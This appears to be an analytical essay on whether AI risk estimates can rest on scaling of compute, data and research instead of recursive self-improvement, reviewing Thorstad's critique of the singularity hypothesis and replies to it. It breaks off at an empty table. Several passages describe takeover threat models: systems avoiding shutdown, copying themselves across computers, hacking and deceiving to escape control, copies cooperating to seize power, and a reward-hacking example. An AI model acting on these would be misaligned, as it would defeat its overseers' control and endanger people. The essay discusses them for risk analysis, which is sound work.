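# Scaling Without Self-Improvement as a Basis for AI Risk Estimates

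## Two accounts of how AI could become dangerous quickly

Artificial intelligence systems have become far more capable since 2019, and a number of philosophers and AI researchers think that future systems could cause a global catastrophe. Their estimates of this risk depend partly on how fast they expect AI to improve. Two explanations of fast improvement recur in the debate. One is that AI systems will take over AI research, with each generation building a better successor. The other is that people and companies will keep spending more on the chips, data and research staff for each new model, which requires no contribution from AI.

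Critics have focused on the self-improvement account. Its strong form is the singularity hypothesis, which claims that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at a sustained, accelerating rate until it far exceeds humans. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the hypothesis partly because large gains in hardware have produced much smaller gains in performance. The singularity-based critique is that doubt about this hypothesis removes much of the support for risk estimates that rest on it. The scaling reply is that more compute, more data and better training made progress fast between 2019 and 2025 without a self-improvement loop, and that this kind of progress is dangerous enough.

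### Making a large model

A large language model is a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers set most of them in a stage called pretraining. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an automatic procedure measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. This repeats over a vast body of writing, much of it from the internet. The model learns whatever grammar and chemistry it has because they help with prediction, without anyone programming them in.

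Further training then refines the model for particular kinds of work, and reinforcement learning (RL) is an important technique for this. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini explain in *Artificial Intelligence* that the designer does not specify how to carry out a task. The system attempts it and receives a reward signal, and the training procedure adjusts the system toward attempts that scored well. A system can score well without doing what its designers intended. In one boat-racing video game, the designers rewarded in-game points, and the system steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. RL works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, because a model can then generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, come largely from RL. heise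 online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes improvements as coming increasingly from this later stage of training.

Scaling depends on compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. Compute is the amount of calculation the chips perform, both in training and each time someone runs the finished model. Data is the text or practice problems from which the model learns. Algorithmic efficiency improves as the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls, mostly through many small improvements in method. Doubling the efficiency of its methods helps a developer about as much as doubling its hardware, so analysts multiply physical compute by efficiency gains and call the product effective compute. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

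### Growth that feeds itself

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the self-improvement account in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, such a machine "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in his essay *Technological Singularity*, Good also judged it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. His proviso about control has held up better. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

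In 2010, David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with premises. He uses AI for a system at human level, AI+ for one above it, and AI++ for one as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. The premises are that, unless something intervenes, there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. In *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers specifies that "before long" means roughly within centuries and "soon after" within decades. The argument depends mostly on the step to AI++. Chalmers supports it with the proportionality thesis that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine that can design something better than itself therefore has a successor that can do the same. He also stipulates a minimum size for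 each step, since ever smaller steps could continue forever and still converge on a ceiling.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom gives a more formal version. The speed of improvement equals the effort going into AI, weighted by its quality ("optimization power"), divided by how hard AI is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Bostrom calls the point at which AI systems begin to supply most of the effort themselves the crossover. After that point, as Bales and colleagues summarize him, any gain in capability adds proportionally to the effort behind the next gain.

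By 2026 the discussion had moved to a narrower and more concrete mechanism, the software feedback loop, in which AI systems find better algorithms and training methods and the improved systems continue this research on the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. It estimates that OpenAI alone can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours, so this would amount to some 20 million researcher-days of work every day, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate also depends on the uncertain assumption that a system as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as present ones.

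### Growth that people pay for

In the scaling account, a company raises money, buys chips and hires researchers, who find more efficient methods. The next model is better, so investors fund another round. This is also a kind of feedback, but it runs through revenue and investors' confidence, and it does not require AI systems to design their successors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which it treats as a sign of sustained commitment to scaling compute.

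Acceleration from scaling alone stops if the money, chips or usable data stop growing, whereas a strong enough software self-improvement loop could continue on a fixed stock of chips.

Fast growth in inputs also does not determine how fast capability grows. Genewein and colleagues think continued scaling could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between. If each equal step in capability takes, say, ten times the effective compute of the step before, exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too.

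### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

One equation covers linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth. In it, a measure of capability, A, grows at a speed of kA^p, where k is a constant. When p = 0, growth is linear, and A rises by the same amount each year. When p = 1, growth is exponential, and A rises by the same percentage each year. When p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and the percentage itself rises as A does. On paper, hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, which is the mathematical sense of "singularity". The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord starts from this equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

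The table shows how many years each curve takes to reach a given level if they all start at 1 and first double after two years.

| Level reached | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 14 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 30 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 1,024 | 2,046 | 20 | 3.996 |

The hyperbolic column follows a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. If AI did the research that doubles computer speed, each doubling would make the researchers twice as fast and halve the time to the next doubling, so speed would grow without limit as the end of year four approached.

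Hardly anyone expects a real system to reach a mathematical singularity, where growth becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord's contribution is to show how demanding the conditions for one are. Each cycle of the self-improvement loop takes time, because someone or something has to design, train and test the next system. Unless that time shrinks toward zero quickly enough, growth can outrun every exponential and still never reach a singularity. He regards this as the default for a strong loop. His argument does not refute the singularity hypothesis, which requires a long period of acceleration but does not require growth to become infinite.

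Some classic arguments for an intelligence explosion don't establish that capability would grow at a rising percentage rate. If capability grows in proportion to its own pth power, the percentage rate rises only when p is greater than 1. In Bostrom's crossover scenario, if effort rises in proportion to capability and resistance stays constant, then p = 1 and growth is exponential, though possibly steep. For the percentage rate to rise, resistance must also fall, and Bostrom argues only that it will probably stay constant or fall. Chalmers's argument doesn't require a rising percentage rate. Steps of a fixed size at fixed intervals produce linear growth, and his conclusion follows if enough of them fit into a few decades.

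The scaling account requires exponential growth in inputs and at least linear growth in capability, lasting until systems reach a dangerous level. It does not require any hyperbolic growth. Whether capability growth is linear or exponential, however, depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord's example is chess, where programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. Because Elo is logarithmic in the odds of winning, the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds against a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone whose argument relies on "exponential" growth in capability should specify the scale.

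### What "non-recursive" can mean

According to the scaling reply, recent progress happened without recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems that are then better at making further improvements. People who call progress non-recursive can mean three different things.

On the strictest reading of scaling without self-improvement, AI contributes nothing to AI research. This comes close to describing the years before 2025, but not 2026. Ord lists small earlier exceptions, the use of AI to find better training algorithms in 2016 and a faster method of matrix multiplication in 2022. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic that Chan and colleagues cite, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Code is a loose proxy for research. A more direct measure, the share of research and development work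 that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, is lower, though it rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

On a looser reading, AI contributes to research, but too little to accelerate progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the self-improvement loop that already exists in some form from an explosion, which would need a loop strong enough to speed up progress with no growth in compute or human researchers. For the case where AI does all the research, Chan and colleagues express this threshold using r, the returns to research effort, which compares how much extra research labour yields with how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. Progress slows if r is below 1, holds steady at exactly 1, and accelerates above 1. In an illustration with r above 1, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about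 76% as long as the one before. If the gap between the two forces were reversed, each doubling would take about 1.3 times as long. The loop would still be running, but only growing inputs from outside could keep up the pace. They judge that automation has not yet brought the gains an explosion would need, and that newer systems are probably getting close.

The remaining possibility is that AI accelerates progress for a while and the effect then fades. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that "Positive feedback does not imply runaway growth". Even on the optimistic estimates, r must eventually drop below 1 as research runs into physical and computational limits. Progress may slow well before that because experiments need more compute than anyone has, a few tasks resist automation and hold up the rest, or training runs take months. Ord sketches a plausible course in which growth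 starts at human speed, speeds up as machines take over the work, settles into a faster but steady exponential once the loop can get no shorter, and finally plateaus.

Writers who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether progress is recursive, because they define self-improvement differently. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, including for cases where people still do nearly all the work and for gains that soon fade. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses an older classification that separates weak self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework and meets diminishing returns, from strong self-improvement, which raises the ability to improve. It puts virtually all current language models in the weak class.

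The scaling reply supports different conclusions depending on what "without self-improvement" means. If it means that AI contributed nothing, the reply is fairly safe as a claim about the years before 2025, but it is little help in forecasting a period when AI writes most of the code. If it means that AI's help was too small to affect the pace, the reply can be used in forecasts, but only by separating the effect of that help from the effect of spending. Defenders of the risk estimates could also appeal to a temporary acceleration from AI's help, which would make progress faster without the sustained acceleration that Thorstad attacks. But they would no longer be relying on scaling alone, and objections about diminishing returns would apply directly to how long the acceleration could last.

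### What a risk estimate is

A risk estimate in this debate is a probability that a catastrophe happens by a stated date. Bales and colleagues define a catastrophe as globally devastating harm, or a threat to human existence, autonomy or potential. They give the example of the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2022 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. A forecast of when AI will reach some level of capability does not estimate harm. For example, published AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of superhuman general-purpose AI by 2047. To turn such a forecast into a risk estimate, a person also has to judge whether these systems would pursue power against human interests, whether they would obtain it, and whether anyone would stop them.

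Faster progress raises the risk estimate in two ways. It makes dangerous systems more likely to arrive before the estimate's cutoff date, and it leaves less time to prepare for them. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer every dose of vaccine.

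The critique of the singularity hypothesis removes one reason to expect AI to become dangerous quickly, and the scaling reply provides another. That reply depends on the premises that inputs grew fast and capability grew with them, that both will keep growing for long enough whether or not AI takes over the research, and that systems at the resulting level would make a catastrophe probable. Critics of the singularity hypothesis also dispute extending trends into the future, so the question is whether the scaling reply answers their critique or shifts the burden of proof onto extrapolations they have equal reason to doubt.

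## What critics of the singularity hypothesis argue

Doubts about an intelligence explosion are older than the present AI boom. Most critics have denied either that "general intelligence" is a coherent notion or that machines will have it any time soon. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that the notion is coherent and that AI may come close to human intelligence, but questions how fast machines would improve. Someone who thinks that roughly human-level AI would already be dangerous can therefore accept nearly everything in the article.

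### The hypothesis that Thorstad attacks

Thorstad takes his definition from the editors of a 2012 anthology. Under this definition, a singularity hypothesis is the claim that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will end in a discontinuity in human history. In Thorstad's version, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, and the discontinuity comes when agents far more intelligent than people control humanity's future. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who defend the hypothesis, set the minimum intelligence for such agents at a hundred to a thousand times the human level.

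Exponential growth is often too slow for this. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Most defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth, and Thorstad's main example is a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Those figures fit a model in which people contribute constant effort, the system adds effort in proportion to its own intelligence I, and recalcitrance (the difficulty of further improvement) falls as 1/I. Intelligence then grows at a rate of c(1 + I)I, starting from I = 1, with c set so that people working alone would double it in 18 months.

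Thorstad argues that the acceleration must last, since many things, including world population, have grown at an accelerating rate for a time and then slowed. A commenter on a forum post summarising the Global Priorities Institute working paper behind the article questions this, asking why more than a few days of explosive growth would be needed if people would by then no longer be the smartest agents or in control of their fate. The disagreement is about what the discontinuity consists of. Growth would have to continue for a long while to produce machines a thousand times more intelligent than people, but much less might be enough for people to lose control.

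### Five objections to the growth claim

Thorstad's first objection concerns the burden of proof. He calls a claim extraordinary if its prior probability is low, so that only strong evidence can make it credible. One such claim, he argues, is that machines will come to exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. Showing that physics permits this is not enough. The objection depends on the size of the predicted growth, not its cause, so it applies with or without self-improvement. A forecast that spending alone would bring AI to the same level would need equally strong evidence, while a forecast of several more years of progress like that of 2019 to 2025 would need far less.

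How low the prior should be is debatable. Another commenter on the summary points to estimates that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run, which would make further acceleration look like the continuation of an old pattern. The commenter accepts that this would not by itself produce a singularity in intelligence. It is unclear how confident Thorstad is. Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a working paper with the same title, and the published abstract calls them "undersupported". Yet the article still includes the remark that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". "Undersupported" fits the arguments better, since he describes them as placing a burden on advocates.

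Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Semiconductor research became about eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. AIs doing research might cope better than people with a growing stock of knowledge, but Thorstad thinks the easy discoveries run out whoever is looking for them.

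This argument applies to any research programme. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, survived that eighteenfold fall because companies put in far more labour and capital. So the article's best example of diminishing returns is also an example of exponential growth that lasted four decades without machines improving themselves. Thorstad calls this unsustainable, and in the long run he is probably right, but an argument about the next several years only needs the growth to last that long.

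Thorstad makes the important concession that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. If each improvement takes 5% more research than the one before, the tenth takes about 55% more than the first, which a growing budget can absorb, but the hundredth takes about 125 times as much. Thorstad doesn't estimate how many such steps separate present systems from dangerous ones, and the value of the concession to his opponents depends on that number. Rising research requirements also don't rule out acceleration in a feedback loop, because the supply of AI research effort could grow faster than the difficulty of the problems. Chan and colleagues express this comparison as r.

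The third obstacle is bottlenecks. Thorstad imagines a program in which engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the work but not the rest. Even if the nine-tenths took no time, the program would run only ten times faster. In a self-improvement loop, the remaining tenth might be mining, building factories or generating power. The same logic applies to any process with several necessary inputs. Thorstad notes that leading scaling laws also allow a single input to limit progress, so a developer with plenty of chips could still run short of data. However, he overstates the result when he writes that one bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. His own arithmetic allows a tenfold speed-up first, and ten years of AI research in one year would be a very large change.

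Thorstad again uses chipmaking as his example of physical limits. Closely packed transistors draw more power and overheat, new plants cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits also apply without a self-improvement loop, and they constrain scaling more than they constrain a software feedback loop, which could run on existing chips. But developers can also get more compute by buying more chips, so the end of Moore's law would make scaling more expensive without stopping it. Thorstad also wrote that the industry was running out of capital. The hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have put into data centres suggest that, for AI, this claim was at least premature.

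The last objection bears most directly on the scaling reply. Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it, citing evidence from chess, Go and weather prediction that exponential increases in computing brought at best linear gains in performance. He adds that transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and that few people would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent. If so, exponential growth in intelligence would require inputs that grow faster than exponentially.

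This reasoning does not involve a self-improvement loop. In a footnote, Thorstad extends it to scaling laws, which are power laws, so cutting a model's prediction error by a given percentage always takes the same multiple of the inputs. He uses this point only to argue against an explosion, not to argue that linear progress would be safe. The comparison also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers had already observed that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on a rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. Thorstad challenges his opponents to supply a metric that shows consistent exponential gains. Ord's metric, the odds of winning at chess, would qualify, but it is hardly a measure of general intelligence.

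All five objections therefore apply to more than self-improvement, though with varying force. An older critique, Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), applies only to self-improvement. Benthall asks how a machine could improve its own ability to predict the world, which he considers part of every intelligent task. It could make its calculations more accurate until they were perfect, and faster until they reached the limit of its hardware. It could not improve its starting assumptions by reasoning alone, because in his model those are whatever it believed before seeing any data. Further improvement would require more hardware and better data, which the machine has to get from outside. He shows that if these become harder to get as the machine improves, growth can eventually become linear. This is a good argument against the idea that a program could rewrite itself into superintelligence.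 It does not apply to scaling, since hardware and data are what AI companies have been buying.

### Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on advocates and argues that the two main philosophical defences don't meet it. Chalmers's defence depends on the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, improvement can level off. If a 10% gain led to 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the series would end only about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers himself calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. His evidence against them is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person, in which a relatively small difference in design ability seems to have made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

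Thorstad objects that the Turing example is a single, favourable data point from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that high returns persist through many generations of machines. He also thinks that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. It is also not obvious that Turing's advantage as a designer was small, or that his machines had any design ability.

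These criticisms defeat the example but not a weaker thesis that Chalmers also offers, which requires proportionality only for one class of systems and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. With gains of 10% each time, a hundredfold increase would take 49 generations. Bales and colleagues add that the process could be indirect and involve years of trial and error, for instance if a better system gave human engineers ideas for a different one. Even so, one mathematician is little evidence that proportionality would hold for 49 generations.

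Thorstad's reply also does not dispute Chalmers's earlier premise that human-level AI would soon lead to AI somewhat above the human level. Chalmers supports this premise by pointing out that people can usually improve a method that works. If machine learning produced a human-level system, its developers could refine the learning algorithm and extend the training. These improvements do not require one machine to design another, so the premise is close to the scaling account.

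Bales and colleagues conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case, partly because of a problem with measurement. The claim that design ability C is proportional to intelligence I means that C = a × I for some constant a, which makes sense only if intelligence comes in amounts that can be multiplied. If we can only rank systems from less to more intelligent, the claim has no content. Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware has the same problem, because it also requires units of intelligence.

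Chalmers avoids this problem by applying the argument to a specific ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming. Thorstad accepts a similar approach in a podcast interview by Haimes (2025), *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, where he says that a combination of IQ tests, exams and benchmarks could stand in for intelligence.

Bostrom gives more detail than Chalmers, and Thorstad works through all of it. Bostrom offers five reasons why recalcitrance might stay low:

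- Once engineers can emulate a human brain on a computer, they may quickly find ways to improve the emulation.
- Systems can learn from much larger bodies of text, such as the Library of Congress.
- Developers can run systems on more and faster hardware.
- A single clever software insight might produce superintelligence.
- Systems might pass a threshold of general reasoning, after which they could turn that reasoning on their own improvement.

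Thorstad finds the emulation, data and hardware scenarios plausible but insufficient for an intelligence explosion. He agrees that training on larger datasets makes systems more capable, but denies that scaling would produce a sudden superintelligence. He regards the software insight and the reasoning threshold as restatements of the hope behind the hypothesis. He also argues that humanity already has the knowledge in the Library of Congress and that it has taken us only so far. This argument is weak because no single person has read more than a tiny part of the library.

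Thorstad's strongest reply concerns the hyperbolic model. Bostrom justifies the assumption that recalcitrance falls as 1/I by supposing that systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and software advances. Thorstad answers that a doubling of hardware is not a doubling of intelligence, and that the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold. With these corrections, the history suggests that improvement has been getting harder, in which case Bostrom's equation would not give even exponential growth. This removes the historical support for the 18-month curve. The curve could still be right, but Bostrom would need to give another reason for it.

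### What the risk argument loses

Thorstad then turns to the best-known argument for existential risk from AI, which he credits to Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It begins with the singularity hypothesis. Bostrom thinks the move to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and a few years, fast enough that a single project could gain a decisive lead and its system could become a "singleton", the only decision-maker at the global level. The argument also relies on the orthogonality thesis, that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis, that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Without the singularity hypothesis, something else has to explain why the move would be fast enough to make a singleton likely and how the system would get the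 "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom gives it.

Thorstad commends attempts to argue for AI risk without the hypothesis, and he names Carlsmith (2021), Ajeya Cotra (2020), and Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. Cotra's work is the closest to the scaling account, since she starts from how much compute it would take to train a human-level system. But he thinks such arguments take on three burdens that the Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument avoided.

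One burden is to show that a single system or project could come to dominate. Slower progress gives rivals time to compete and everyone else time to react. Fast scaling doesn't fully meet this burden, because several companies can buy chips and may reach similar capabilities at about the same time. Bales and colleagues describe routes to power that don't require a single dominant system or project. Copies of capable systems could become numerous enough to take power if they cooperated, or people could hand over control voluntarily, as when a military lets AI run its drones. Anyone making an argument based on these routes has to explain why many systems would cooperate against people, or why people would give up so much control.

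Anyone estimating the risk must also show that the systems could cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's superpowers with hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad replies that even using every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so it is not enough to show that AI could misfire weapons or cause a financial disaster. Faster progress does little to show that a system could cause an existential catastrophe, because it changes when the system arrives, not what it can do on arrival. However, Bales and colleagues also count globally devastating harm, such as a nuclear war, as a catastrophe, which makes the burden much lighter for estimates that use their definition.

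Critics argue that those who warn of AI risk must still show that it is urgent to act now. If the danger is distant, safety research on present systems may prove useless, much as methods for making rule-based programs safe may be useless for neural networks. Later generations would also know more and have more money. The scaling reply denies that the danger is distant. If scaling does bring dangerous systems within years, these objections mostly do not apply.

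Thorstad criticizes opponents who respond by weakening the hypothesis. In the interview with Haimes, he says that a "weak" version, in which AI improves without accelerating and stops near the human level, is a different claim that needs its own discussion. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, defends a weak version and argues that it is nearly as worrying as the strong one. Thorstad is right that a new claim needs its own evidence. But he also says that by around 2021 other arguments for concern about AI were improving and had better data, and he warns fellow sceptics against ungrounded forecasts of what AI will never do.

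### From "no loop" to "no risk"

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, goes further than Thorstad. He finds no case of sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the record from 2023 to 2025. By his account, people conceived every major design advance, and experiments in self-improvement brought modest gains for a cycle or two before levelling off. He writes that this absence, after sixty years of waiting, "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism of near-term existential catastrophe."

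A Bayesian update changes a probability according to how strongly a theory predicted what happened. Suppose someone thought an explosion 20% likely to happen eventually. If they believed that the theory, if true, gave an 80% chance of seeing a loop by the end of 2025, its absence should cut their estimate to about 5%. If they had put that chance at 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. The absence of a loop is therefore strong evidence against Good's expectation of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021. It is much weaker evidence against the view that a loop would begin only once AI could contribute substantially to AI research, which is when Bales and colleagues place the start of the process. For most of those sixty years no machine could do such work. By August 2026, on Anthropic's figures, AI was doing a substantial part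 of it. That isn't an explosion, but the record to November 2025 provides little evidence about what such systems can do.

Even a large drop in confidence that a self-improvement loop will occur would lower a risk estimate only to the extent that the estimate depended on one. El Louadi criticizes *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both of which he reads as resting on Good's and Bostrom's reasoning. His evidence has less force against a forecast based on spending, because a defender of the scaling reply would also say that developers buy improvements with huge and rising inputs, that gains follow smooth scaling laws, and that progress has been, in his words, "rapid but largely continuous".

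El Louadi offers some evidence that this spending-driven growth is slowing. Annual research and development spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks, whatever is happening to their other abilities. He also asserts that standard techniques have cut catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude each year. If true, that would be a reason to worry less about any route to powerful AI, with or without a self-improvement loop, but he gives no figures.

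## The reply that scaling alone is fast enough

People who make the scaling reply start from the same smooth record of progress that El Louadi finds reassuring, but they see it as a reason for concern. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies will keep increasing the compute, data and research that go into AI for some years.
2. These growing inputs will keep producing more capable systems.
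3. Some of those systems will reach a dangerous level while the growth lasts.
4. Safeguards will lag behind.
5. Catastrophe therefore has a substantial probability.

None of the premises involves self-improvement, so a person can reject the singularity hypothesis and still accept all four. But someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all four together only 41%. The conclusion also needs a further premise, because a dangerous system with weak safeguards may still do no harm. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses six premises to reach a catastrophe by 2070. The first is that building the relevant systems will become possible and affordable by then, however developers get there.

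### From forum posts to research papers

Well before scaling was the obvious route to powerful systems, people argued that AI could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) complained that sceptics treated the explosion as the whole case for concern. She thought an explosion relatively likely, but expected general AI to be an existential risk "even if I knew for sure that intelligence explosion were impossible". She argued that companies and governments want the most powerful system they can get as soon as possible. She also relied on instrumental convergence, and added that a system with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers, making it hard to shut down. Krakovna doubted that slower progress would keep people in control, because universities and governments might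 fail to keep up even with a system that took years to reach human level. She assumed that general AI would arrive, at a time when the median expert estimate was around 2050, and did not explain what would drive the progress.

In a LessWrong post, *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, AlexMennen (2017) argued that an intelligence explosion would come first if AI surpassed people at programming AI before it surpassed them at gaining power. In the reverse order, AI could gain a decisive advantage without an explosion. A capable system might even refuse to build a successor because it could not make the successor share its preferences. The reverse order was a reasonable guess in 2017, when machines were bad at programming AI. It looks less likely now that AI writes most of the code at a leading developer.

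The same post concedes that, without an explosion, an AI would exceed people by a smaller margin and would be more likely to fail. It also concedes that containment would have a better chance, that people would see the danger coming, and that several systems might gain power at about the same time. Anyone who makes the scaling reply has to address these concessions, since most of them are reasons to think that safeguards might keep up.

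Commenters replying to Thorstad brought compute into the argument. One, responding to the Global Priorities Institute summary of his paper, objected to treating data, algorithms and compute as independent bottlenecks. Developers short of data, the commenter argued, can look for methods that need less of it or use compute to generate more, and developers stuck on algorithms "can just keep scaling up". This works only to the extent that one input can replace another. Another commenter argued that nobody has to show that machines will become vastly smarter than people, because "orders of magnitude more effective intellectual labour from AI than from humans" would be enough for practical purposes.

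In the same discussions, a defender of Thorstad's paper distinguished accelerated growth, where the rate jumps to a higher level, from accelerating growth, where the rate keeps rising. The singularity hypothesis is about accelerating growth, but the scaling reply requires only accelerated growth, and perhaps not even that if present rates are already fast enough.

Statements from 2025 give compute a larger role. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the feedback loop as one of several reasons why AI would not stall near the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and an AI can be given ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. They did so without a self-improvement loop,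 but Go has exact rules and a clear winner, which most research does not. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in. That estimate is based more on their belief that developers cannot give such systems the right goals than on any forecast of speed.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, argues that existential risk can be expected to rise as developers devote more compute to agents (AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions), because more dangerous plans take more computation. More compute makes a loss of control more likely by improving the skills a system needs to escape, such as hacking and deception. It also makes the result worse if the system can design bioweapons or control robots. The argument gives the direction of the change but not its size, so risk could rise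 steadily with compute and still be small.

A sceptic in the online thread *Why are we worried about ASI* called this kind of argument a "bait and switch". The sceptic said that people who are asked about the explosion fall back on a list of small problems, much like those of other technologies, which society can handle in normal ways. That criticism is fair against anyone who bases a probability on the explosion and keeps the same probability after giving up the explosion. It doesn't apply to Krakovna, who never made her concern depend on the explosion. The sceptic also said that a lot depended on whether language models could do new science, and expected that they would not be very good at it. By 2026 that expectation had proved wrong. Genewein and colleagues list an AI-generated proof about when the equations of fluid flow break down, and nearly a thousand security flaws that AI found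 in the Linux operating system.

Genewein and colleagues also give the most careful statement of the scaling route. They treat it as separate from recursive improvement, and as the only route to superintelligence that can be forecast by fitting past data. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, in ten years developers could run ten billion copies for each one they can run today, which is more than one per living person. Even if investment stopped growing, cheaper hardware and better methods would cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. Running billions of fast, human-level systems might itself amount to superintelligence, so they suggest the central question is whether scaling can continue for long enough. They don't conclude that catastrophe is likely.

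Many AI researchers doubt that more inputs will be enough. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* reports a March 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues likewise describe a fairly broad consensus that present methods need additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training. This is a serious objection to the view that bigger versions of today's models will be enough. It has less force if ordinary research, which the scaling reply counts among the inputs, supplies the missing methods, or if systems short of general intelligence would already be dangerous.

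### A forecast without a feedback loop

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the fullest numerical version of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They use "intelligence explosion" for any route by which AI comes to exceed humanity's combined thinking power, with or without a feedback loop.

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could contribute as much as all the AI systems in the world. AI reaches parity when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would, which they think is fairly likely within a decade or two. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year and AI research effort grows many times faster, so once the two are comparable in size, the total grows at nearly the AI rate.

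The table shows how abrupt this change would be if AI effort grew fivefold every year, with human effort at parity set to 1.

| Years from parity | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth of total over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
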